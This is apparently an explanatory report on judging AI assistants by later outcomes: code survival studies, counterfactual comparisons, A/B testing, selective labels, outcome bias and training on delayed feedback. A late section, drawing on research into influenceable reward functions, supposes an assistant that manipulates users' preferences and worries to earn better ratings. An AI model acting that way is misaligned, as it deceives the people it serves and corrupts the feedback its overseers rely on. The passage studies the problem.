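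The human labels also contain errors. The team later audited 200 pull requests labelled as human and estimated that about 21% came from simple automated programs, such as those that update software libraries, and that 5.5% showed signs of AI involvement that the dataset had missed. The automated programs contributed too few lines to affect the results. No audit can detect chatbot code that a developer pasted in without leaving a trace.

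### One set of code, 88 analyses

Other researchers had reached different conclusions about how long agents' code lasts. In November 2026, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how far such conclusions depend on the method. They returned to the code from their first study and varied nine choices:

- how to follow a line when it moves
- which files to include
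- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
- which edits count as modifications
- how to infer the reason for an edit
- whether to compare code across projects or only within them
- how to calculate uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who made the change

A common shortcut is to track a line by its position in the file, but a tool that does this may report a false change whenever someone inserts text above the line or renames the file. In a manual check, only 35.9% of the changes that such a tool reported were real, compared with 98.7% for a tool that tracked the line itself.

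It is reasonable to count code by line, by pull request or by block of consecutive lines, but each choice answers a different question. Across all projects in the study, the hazard ratio for changes to code from Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, compared with human code was 0.90 when each line counted once, 1.19 when each pull request counted once and 1.56 when each block counted once. One pull request contained 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and few of them ever changed. Leaving it out raised the line-based ratio from 0.90 to 1.42.

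The researchers combined several of the choices into 88 specifications, each a complete way of doing the analysis. Half concerned Devin and half concerned agents that a developer supervises more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot. For Devin, 22 specifications compared code across projects. Of these, 15 showed Devin's code changing sooner than people's when the analysis treated every line as independent. Only 3 did when the analysis used clustering by repository, which accounts for the tendency of lines in one project to change together.

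Clustering is the better choice here because a commit that reformats a 5,000-line file produces 5,000 events but reflects only one decision. Treating such events as independent made the confidence intervals about 50 times too narrow. For Devin's ratio of 0.90, the interval was 0.88 to 0.91 without clustering and 0.43 to 1.89 with it. The three remaining findings were no more than chance would produce, since the researchers often got as many when they randomly shuffled the labels for who wrote the code.

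None of the 22 specifications that compared Devin's code with human code in the same projects showed a difference in how long the code lasted. But only 31 projects had code from both, so the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more. Devin's code could still last somewhat longer or shorter than human code.

For the supervised agents, the estimated hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of the 44 specifications, meaning that their code tended to last longer. With clustering, their code lasted significantly longer in 24 specifications and significantly less time in 1. This supports the first study's result for these agents, but much of the support comes from Copilot, and there is too little evidence on the other agents in the group to judge them separately.

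### Why someone changed the code

A change counts against the original code only if its purpose was to repair a fault. Researchers usually infer the purpose from the commit message, often by searching for words such as "fix" or "bug". In the first study, the researchers matched whole words only, then tested a search that also matched parts of words. In that test, the keyword "auth", meant to find changes to login and security code, matched "Co-authored-by", which agents add to their commits. As a result, commits about testing and security appeared to make up 29.7% of the changes to agents' code, compared with 3.9% in the whole-word search.

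Even careful keyword rules did poorly in the re-analysis. Rahman and colleagues compared them with 618 human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The rules scored 0.38. Three language models scored between 0.69 and 0.71, about the same as the agreement between two people (0.68).

The rules misclassified one commit in a project called lingo.dev as a repair because its message began with "fix". The commit restyled 128 lines written by Devin so that they would pass an automatic style check.

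The earlier keyword rules classified about a third of the changes to agents' code as bug fixes. When the researchers used language models instead and corrected for the models' errors, the share was about a quarter for code by supervised agents, Devin and people. In the hand-labelled sample, repairs made up more of the changes to supervised agents' code than to people's (28.1% compared with 21.1%), but this gap did not appear in the thousands of other commits.

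### Studies that disagree

Xia and Miller (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about repairs in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, which followed code in 182 projects for about a year. Lines written by agents were changed at about the same overall rate as lines written by people (hazard ratio 1.11, 0.85 to 1.45), but their rate of repairs was 49% higher (5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The overall rates could be similar because agents' lines were less likely to be changed for other reasons, such as formatting.

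The re-analysis applied the designs of five published studies to its own data, as closely as the data allowed. The studies were by Xia and Miller, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues, Kraishan, and Sawada and colleagues.

| Study | Published result | Similar design on the re-analysis data |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Similar survival, more repairs to agents' code | Similar survival; fewer or more repairs depending on how commits are classified, neither significant |
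| Popescu and colleagues | People's code lasts longer than every agent's | After three weeks, people's code had lasted better than Claude Code's and Devin's but worse than Codex's and Copilot's |
| Kraishan | Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor need less follow-up than people; Codex and Devin need about as much | Copilot needs less; no agent differs after allowing for the project |
| Sawada and colleagues | People do about 83% of the later work on agents' files | People do 88.2% |
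| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Agents' merges have 1.62 times the odds of a verified fix | 0.86 times the odds of any change, not significant |

The last row doesn't contradict the original finding, because a verified fix and a change of any kind are different outcomes. The first row is more of a problem, because the hazard ratio for repairs to agents' code was 0.68 with keyword rules applied first and 1.37 with labels from language models. The second figure is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49, and their classifier agreed very well with human labels, though they checked it on only 100 commits. Their result may well be right for the projects they studied, but it needs confirmation with a second method of classification.

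Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the original code also wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merges. In the re-analysis, people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code. Both figures can be true because the second counts all changes, and most changes aren't fixes.

An agent's later changes to its own code are also ambiguous evidence of failure. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days. The researchers read 20 of these changes and found that 14 continued the original task or started the next one in a series. A developer who treated every quick follow-up as a sign of a bad answer would penalise the agent for working in stages.

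Outcomes also depend on the project. Xia and Miller found that agents' code changed sooner, relative to people's, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. The hazard ratio was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. Reviewers may catch weak code before it merges, or projects that skip reviews may differ in other ways. Either way, the same reply could have a good record in one project and a poor one in another.

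## Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise

SZZ can trace the wholesaler's wrong tax total back to the assistant's rounding line, but that doesn't show that the reply left the owner worse off. Without the reply, the owner might have written the same faulty line themselves after a long evening's work. They might have bought an accounting program that got the tax right. Or they might have kept adding up invoices on paper and made mistakes there too.

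### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe this comparison with potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome for a user who gets the reply, and Y(0) is the outcome for the same user, in the same circumstances, without it. The effect of the reply on that user is Y(1) − Y(0).

Suppose the outcome is the number of hours the owner spends on the problem. With the assistant, the function takes one hour and the later repair takes three, so Y(1) = 4. If the owner would otherwise have written the same faulty function in five hours and needed the same repair, Y(0) = 8. The effect is −4, so the faulty reply saved four hours. If the owner would instead have spent one hour installing a working accounting program, Y(0) = 1 and the reply added three hours.

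Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Once the owner has accepted the code, Y(0) can't be observed, even with more time or better records. Trying both options in turn doesn't solve this, because the owner knows about the rounding problem after the first attempt.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, add that the question is not precise until someone names the alternative, which they call the "counterfactual foil". A woman who took two aspirins for a headache might otherwise have taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head.

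Whether an assistant looks useful can depend on what it is compared with. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Oxford trial with medical scenarios. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with or without a language model. The models therefore look useful compared with random guessing, which would have scored 20%, but not compared with people's normal methods, such as a web search. People using their normal methods also had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant medical condition, so on that task the models look harmful. A user's normal method is usually the right comparison, since it is what they would probably have done without the assistant.

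That comparison is getting harder to make for programmers. Some stayed out of METR's second trial because they would not work without AI, so their realistic alternative to one assistant is another assistant.

Developers of AI systems can reconstruct part of the missing outcome. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that they can run an AI system on past cases, while a person can't decide the same case again as if for the first time. A developer could give the owner's old request to a newer model and test whether the function it writes rounds correctly. But this wouldn't show whether the owner would have accepted the function, or edited it and introduced a different error.

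### Average effects and blame for one reply

Nobody can see how the same user would have fared with both the old and new versions of a model, but a company can compare groups. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns some users to the old version and others to the new one. The groups are then alike on average except for the version, so the difference between their average outcomes is an estimate of the new version's average effect.

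*False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) lists two assumptions behind this estimate. Everyone in a group must get the same treatment, and one user's treatment must not affect another user's outcome. AI products can violate both assumptions. If a company updates its model every few hours, as Cursor has done, a month-long test of "the new version" covers many models. If a programmer with the new version merges faulty code, the program may crash for a colleague who has the old version.

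The company also has to compare everyone it assigned to each version, whether or not they followed the replies. If it instead compares followers with non-followers, the result will again reflect differences between the people themselves, which produced a gap even in the hobby group of Luettgau and colleagues.

A successful A/B test shows which version gives better results on average, but not whether a particular reply caused a particular failure. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with the case of more than 3,000 women who sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court was willing to consider the general claim only for the highest dose, 80 mg. In the two cases it examined closely, it found that the women could not establish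 that the drug was responsible.

An invented example shows why even a perfect trial leaves the individual question open. Suppose the old version of an assistant would fail 1,000 out of 100,000 users and the new version would fail 900. At least two situations fit these totals:

| Situation | Fail only with the old version | Fail only with the new version | Fail with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version harms nobody | 100 | 0 | 900 |
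| New version harms as many as possible | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |

The trial would give the same result in both situations. If a user of the new version has a failure, the chance that the old version would have avoided it could be anything from 0 to 100%. If a user of the old version has a failure, the chance that the new version would have prevented it is at least 10%, because the new version must have prevented at least 100 of the 1,000 failures.

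Dawid and colleagues give a general formula for this minimum. It is 1 − 1/RR, or zero if that is negative, where RR is the failure rate with the version the user had divided by the rate with the alternative. Here RR is 1.0/0.9, which gives 10%. If RR is above 2, the version the user had more likely than not caused the failure, but a smaller RR doesn't rule this out. The formula assumes that the user is similar to the people in the trial.

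*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that, except in special cases, even an infinitely large A/B test can't determine how many users a change has harmed. Information about the users can narrow the range, though. Suppose half of the 100,000 users ask about tax. The old version never fails them and the new one fails 1.8% of them, while for everyone else the old version fails 2% and the new one never fails. The overall failure rates are still 1.0% and 0.9%, but the company now knows that the change harms 900 people, all of them with tax questions.

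A company that looked only at the average would release the new version. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) warns that average effects in A/B tests are often small, which means many users could be worse off even when the average improves.

### How many cases a rare outcome needs

Later outcomes also require much larger trials than immediate reactions do, because failures are usually rarer than clicks. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, describe a standard rule for the number of cases needed in each group:

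n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here d is the difference between the two rates and p is their average. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

Suppose a new version lowers the acceptance rate by a tenth, from 30% to 27%. Then p is 0.285, d is 0.03, and each group needs about 3,600 cases. If the new version instead lowers the failure rate by a tenth, from 1.0% to 0.9%, p is 0.0095, d is 0.001, and each group needs about 150,000. A product that handles 10,000 suitable requests a day would need less than a day to collect enough cases for the acceptance test, but a month for the failure test, plus the time failures take to appear.

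The rule assumes that cases are independent, but replies to the same user tend to succeed or fail together. In a small worked example, Zhou and colleagues calculate that a test needs 1,440 sessions per group if sessions are independent and 3,986 once the calculation allows for repeated use by the same people. One of their real tests needed four weeks instead of the one week estimated with the simpler rule.

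*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya of AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that reads clinicians' notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included missed diagnoses and return visits with unresolved symptoms.

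Agweyu and colleagues planned for 9,000 patient visits, enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. By the rule, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.8% would take about 75,000 patients per group, and more after allowing for patients who share a clinician.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 90 patients to the AI group and 585 to the other. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 103 clinicians, large differences can still occur by chance.

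Reviewers judged that clinicians with AI Consult recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Patient satisfaction on the day was the same in both groups. The trial's results make a large benefit to patients unlikely, but are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study at the same clinics, had a similar problem. It covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not significant. By the rule above, detecting a difference that small would take about 25,000 patients per group, more than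 the study would have had even if every patient had answered. The study also leaves open whether fewer errors could serve as a surrogate for better health.

### What silence means

Most accepted replies never lead to a complaint, but the lack of a complaint may be only weak evidence that a reply was sound. In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 accepted replies are faulty. The faults in 60 of them surface, and users report 18 of those. Users also wrongly blame 18 sound replies, perhaps after breaking the code themselves. Of the 964 replies that draw no complaint, 82 are faulty, which is about 8.5%, compared with 10% of all accepted replies.

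| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Sound | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 36 | 964 | 1,000 |

Half of the 36 reports are wrong. Of the 964 unreported replies, 82 (8.5%) are faulty. The rate among all replies is 10%, so the lack of a report is only slight evidence that a reply was sound. Even if users reported every fault that surfaced, 40 of the 922 unreported replies (4.3%) would be faulty.

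Sparse and mistaken reports also make versions harder to compare. Suppose a new version lowers the share of faulty replies from 10% to 9%. If the company could see every fault, it would need about 14,000 replies per group to detect the change. If it has only users' reports, and users report faulty and sound replies at the same rates as before, the share of replies with a report falls from 3.6% to 3.44%. Detecting that drop would take about 212,000 replies per group.

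The reporting rate may change too. If a new version is just as faulty but so convincing that users report only 9 faults instead of 18, total reports fall from 36 to 27. The company would mistake this 25% drop in reports for an improvement.

One remedy is to test a random sample of the silent cases. If the company tested 200 of them thoroughly, it would expect to find about 17 faults. The estimated fault rate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, but it would not depend on who chose to complain.

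### Outcomes that never get a chance to happen

When a user rejects a reply, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had used it. If a programmer dismisses a suggestion, for example, nobody learns whether the code would have worked. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a person's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it in bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

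D'Amour encountered the problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI system could choose borrowers better than its loan officers, but it had repayment records only for people the officers had approved.

Suppose the officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of those default, a rate of 10%. An AI system would have approved 500 of those 600, of whom 40 defaulted, and 100 applicants the officers turned down. If all of those 100 would have repaid, the system's default rate is 40 in 600, or 6.7%. If none would have, it is 140 in 600, or 23.3%. The officers' 10% falls between these rates, so we can't tell from the records whether the system is better or worse.

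An analyst could estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that the rejected applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar files. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out when this works. Among cases with the same recorded details, the decision must not depend on the unknown outcome, and some of those cases must have been approved.

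A loan officer who has met the applicant may break the first condition by acting on an impression that isn't in the file. A programmer who rejects a suggestion because it clashes with an unwritten rule of the project also breaks it, so the suggestions they accept are a poor guide to how the rejected ones would have performed.

Outcomes can also go missing after random assignment. In METR's second trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. Suppose ten tasks each take two hours with AI. Without it, nine take two hours and one takes 20, for an average of 3.8 hours. If the developer abandons the 20-hour task, the average without AI falls to two hours and the benefit of AI disappears from the data.

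In the first trial, Becker and colleagues asked developers to complete every task once it was assigned. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, a reassuringly small difference. They chose to drop another 24, most often because the task was too hard. Those could have biased the result if developers actually dropped them because they weren't allowed to use AI.

### Breaks between the reply and the result

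Users often change advice before acting on it. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had given its most serious warning. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of them, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. If a patient recovers after a clinician follows only part of the advice, the outcome alone doesn't show whether that part helped.

Users can also receive useful advice and not use it. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, depending on the model, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers named one. Users also contributed to bad replies. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed.

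Sometimes several replies contribute to one failure. Suppose one reply gives the wholesaler the faulty invoice function and another supplies a test with a three-line invoice, which the function passes. If either reply had been better, the books would have been right, so each was a cause of the error. Dawid and colleagues make the same point about a man with lung cancer who smoked and lived beside a polluted road. The probabilities that each factor caused the disease can add up to more than 100%. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to divide the blame among the replies into shares that must total 100%.

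In other cases, changing a single reply would have made no difference. If two replies had independently recommended the wrong rounding, and either was enough to persuade the owner, replacing one would not have prevented the errors in the books, so testing the replies one at a time would identify neither as a cause.

The user's own work adds to the uncertainty, especially with tools that people supervise closely. In the audit by Rahman and colleagues, the agent made substantive changes in 98.4% of the pull requests labelled as Devin's, but only in 82.8% of those labelled as a supervised assistant's.

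The result may also appear in a different account or product. A user might get advice on a phone and report the problem on a laptop, or ask one company's assistant to repair code that another company's assistant wrote. *The Identity Fragmentation Bias* (2020) analyses how such split records distort estimates. Suppose a company assigns versions separately to each user's phone and laptop, with equal probability, and half of the failures caused by a reply on one device are recorded on the other. Those failures are counted against the version on the other device, whichever it is, so a true difference of two percentage points between the versions appears as one. If the version also influences which device people use, the measured difference can be too large or too small.

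Joining the records would solve much of this, but privacy rules and promises often prevent it. In the Kenyan trial, the clinics removed names, contact details and national identity numbers before the model processed any notes, so there was no direct way to look up a patient's later outcome from the model's input. The researchers could follow patients only because they had asked for consent and telephoned them on days 3 and 14. Even so, they lost touch with 90 patients in the two groups, could not match another 13 to a medical record, and excluded 306 who had seen clinicians from both groups.

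## When a bad result does not show that the answer was bad

Even a company that knew exactly how every reply had turned out could misjudge the replies, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. If one treatment for damp works in 80% of houses and the only alternative works in 60%, an assistant should recommend the first, even though one in five users who follow that advice will still have a damp wall.

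A single comparison can favour the worse adviser. Suppose one assistant recommends the treatment that works 80% of the time to one user, and another recommends the treatment that works 60% of the time to a second user. The chance that only the first user gets a dry wall is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. The chance that only the second does is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. When the two results differ, the worse advice looks better about 27% of the time (12 in 44).

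### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People tend to judge a decision by its result even when they know the odds. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for it in five experiments, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients.

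The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions. Across all the matched cases, success raised ratings by 0.70 points. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no showed the bias too.

Students might have suspected that a physician knew more than the description included, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man gave up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also gave a man who took the sure $200 a lower rating if the gamble would have won (9.3) than if it would have lost (15.1).

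The last experiment resembles a user's decision about whether to rely on an assistant again. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red cards, but not after a red card.

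The classmate who lost both times had made better decisions than the one who won both times. Yet 13 students became more willing to let the winner choose again and 1 became less willing, while 3 became more willing to let the loser choose again and 12 became less willing.

The early experiments were small, but a larger one found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Only 44 participants said that the outcome shouldn't count, and among them the gap was still 0.75. Most of the others thought the outcome was relevant, so they weren't breaking a rule they accepted. Neither study included a version without an outcome, so it is unclear whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered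 them.

Knowing a result also makes it seem more likely to have happened, which is called hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff told people how a situation had ended, then asked what probability others who did not know the ending would have given it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave. A user whose supplier delivers late may likewise conclude that the assistant should have predicted the delay. Outcome bias can then lower the user's rating further, since it affects even people who know the true odds.

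Still, learning from a result is often reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the adviser knew, particularly if the adviser has a motive to hide it. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be careful, and right 90% of the time, or careless, and right 50% of the time. One wrong answer should raise the user's estimate that it is careless from 50% to 83%, or 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1). But if the user already knows that the recommended treatment works in 80% of houses and that nothing works better, its failure in one house is not evidence against the advice.

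### Scoring many forecasts together

One way to reduce the effect of luck is to have the assistant state a probability before anyone knows the result, then score many cases together. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of (p − o)². Here p is the stated probability of success, and o is 1 if the advice succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Suppose 100 users follow some advice and 80 succeed:

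| Stated chance of success | Score for each success | Score for each failure | Average over 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The accurate forecast has the best average score, although the overconfident one scores better in each of the 80 successes. An assistant can improve on the accurate forecast by distinguishing users with different chances of success. If it correctly gives half of them a 95% chance and the other half 65%, its expected score falls to about 0.14.

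However, an assistant can forecast well and still give bad advice. If it recommends a treatment with a 5% chance of success, and says so, its expected score is 0.05, which is a good score, since lower is better. The company would therefore also have to compare how often each assistant's recommendations succeed. By the sample-size rule used for A/B tests, it would need about 300 users per assistant to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 70%.

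Someone must also define success in advance. This is easy for advice about fixing a damp wall, which is either dry after six months or not. It is much harder for advice about whether to leave a job or a marriage, because the user may not know beforehand what would count as a good result.

### What a fully informed person would want

What a person wants at the time is not enough to determine what is good for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. Full-information accounts in philosophy define a person's good by what they would want if they knew everything relevant.

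Peter Railton proposed an influential full-information theory of well-being in 1986, which Shemmer (2011) examines in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. Railton imagines an idealised version of a person who has full and vivid information about themselves and their circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. On his account, the person's good is what this idealised self would want the actual self to want.

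The definition separates the two selves because information can change a person's tastes. In Shemmer's example, the informed self has tried many wines and wants an expensive one. But he knows that his actual self has a less refined palate and would not enjoy the wine enough to justify its price, so he doesn't want his actual self to want it.

Railton's account also explains how results can teach people what is good for them. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) recounts his example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk, when clear liquids would help him. If Lonnie happens to drink clear liquids and feels better, he may come to want them the next time he is ill. His later experience is then a better guide than his first desire. This kind of learning requires a recurring problem and a noticeable effect. The Claude users who never discovered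 that their beliefs were false did not meet these conditions.

Lonnie's drink was a means to health, which he already wanted. Zhuang argues that the account has more trouble with things people value for their own sake. His example is David, who could listen to dull news on the radio or go to a nearby music festival that he doesn't know about. With full information David might come to love music, but if he has no feeling for music now, it isn't obvious that this gives him a reason to go. Similarly, an outcome is better evidence that advice achieved an aim than that the aim was worth having.

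Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, the informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* outlines two ways Sobel considers for gaining this knowledge. The informed self could live the lives one after the other, but it would then bring memories into the second life that the person whose life it is would not have. Someone who remembers living in a city can't experience village life as a person who has never left the village does. The informed self could instead forget each life before starting the next, but its judgements after different lives might then conflict.

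Gwern replies that the argument requires a judge who never errs, a standard no ethical theory could meet. A fallible judge might still rank most pairs of lives correctly.

Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. First, people may not care what their informed selves want. For example, suppose a woman who freely points out her friends' faults has no empathy. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how this affects them, but she may be unmoved by what that self wants. Second, an informed self who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity might no longer have a stable personality on which to base a preference.

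Norlin answers that these objections apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about their options. An account based on what the person can know could survive them. Informed interest is a modest standard of this kind, limited to the facts available at the time and the user's existing aims. It is enough for choosing a television but gives less guidance to someone deciding whether to change their aims.

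### The one fact that hindsight adds

A hindsight rating falls well short of even this modest standard. The user knows how things went, but may still not know the odds, how the alternative would have gone, or which effects are yet to come. The known outcome can also outweigh everything else in the user's rating.

Suppose an assistant advises people to spend an hour backing up their files before a system upgrade. Without a backup, 2% of them would lose files that take 200 hours each to recreate. Among 100 users, the backups take 100 hours and save an expected 400 hours of recreating files, so the advice is good. But for 98 of the 100 the upgrade goes smoothly, and in hindsight the backup looks like a wasted hour.

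If those 98 give the advice 3 out of 5 and the two whose files it saved give it 5, the average is 3.04. If another assistant tells 100 similar people not to bother, and 98 give it 5 while the two who lose their files give it 1, its average is 4.92. Collecting more ratings would not correct this, because a loss of 200 hours can lower a rating by only four points. Adding up the hours would give the right answer, so the problem here is with the ratings rather than the outcomes.

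Baron and Hershey suggest re-examining decisions that turn out badly from the point of view the decision-maker had at the time. A developer could go further and have a reviewer judge the reply using the odds and the user's request, without learning the result. The result could not bias that reviewer, who would probably favour the backup.

### When the advice changes the judge

Users' values may also have changed by the time they rate advice in hindsight. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines a person who will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they stay single. This person will regret either choice, so regret alone can't show which advice was better.

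Changed preferences can also produce unearned praise. Shemmer considers an informed self who converts to a religion when the facts permit but do not require it. The informed self then wants the actual self to convert, although converting would be unreasonable from the actual self's point of view. A user who converted on an assistant's advice might later praise that advice, though someone with the user's original outlook would have no reason to agree.

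Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A person's cognitive state at step t, θ_t, includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The function R_θ gives the value that a person in state θ places on the assistant's actions. Because those actions can change θ, a developer who wants to maximise the total value must first decide which state's R_θ to use when calculating it.

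In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially values this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values it at +100. If the system shows them three times, the total depends on which Bob judges:

| Whose judgement counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 | 300 |
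| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |

A hindsight rating resembles the second row, in which the final Bob approves even of the step that changed him. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human preferences is similar, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A rating given weeks later leaves more time for influence.

Relying on the original Bob would avoid this result but cause others. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would try to keep him one, even if he began to change his mind. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike the life once he has it. A system that serves only his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write, however unhappy the life made him.

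Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The most careful one allows a course of action only if every version of the person that could result considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the developer knows everyone's preferences and how they change. The choice is harder for real developers, who don't know this.

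We can't tell from the numbers alone whether to trust a person's earlier or later judgement. A music student who hates practising scales and later comes to love it would produce the same numbers, and many people would trust the student's later judgement. The answer depends on how the change came about. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food but later orders fast food. If her doctor has since told her that her health problem is gone, her new preference deserves weight. But if the assistant talked her out of her worries because she gives better ratings when she is content, her satisfaction is poor evidence that it served her.

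### Where the immediate reaction is the better evidence

Immediate reactions have one clear advantage over later judgements, because a user who doesn't yet know the result can't be biased by it. For some requests, the reaction is also close to what the user wanted. If someone asks for a joke and laughs, the joke has worked, whatever happens later. Users are also good judges of whether a reply was rude, whether they could follow an explanation and whether the assistant understood the request. When a user writes "no, I meant the other file", there is seldom a reason to wait for more evidence that the assistant misunderstood.

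Comfort can also be valuable without lasting. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the small advantage of hobby chats had disappeared by the follow-up. That isn't a failure for someone who only wanted a pleasant 20 minutes, but a follow-up questionnaire would not detect the benefit.

Later measures of code can be misleading in the same way. Suppose the wholesaler wants to know how many of last month's invoices the rounding error affected. The assistant writes a short script, and the owner runs it, notes the number and deletes the script. A retention measure would count every line as lost, although the script did its job. Some of the agents' code that developers deleted in the SWE-chat sessions may also have done its job, and the survival figures can't distinguish it from code that failed.

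Even here, the owner's satisfaction is good evidence only that the script ran and answered the question. If the script skipped discounted invoices, the number would be wrong and the owner would be just as pleased. Similarly, a user may find an explanation clear even though it is false. A person with chest pain may feel calmer after an assistant tells them it is probably indigestion. They are the best judge of whether they feel calmer, but that feeling is not evidence about their heart.

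## Training a model on results that arrive late

When immediate reactions are a poor guide to what serves the user, a developer can try to train on later outcomes instead. But the assistant keeps changing in the meantime, so the version that wrote a reply may be long out of use by the time anyone learns that the reply failed.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor already routinely trains models on quick user reactions. Its code-completion model, Tab, learns from whether users accept or reject each suggestion, and RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, and could release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as often as every five hours.

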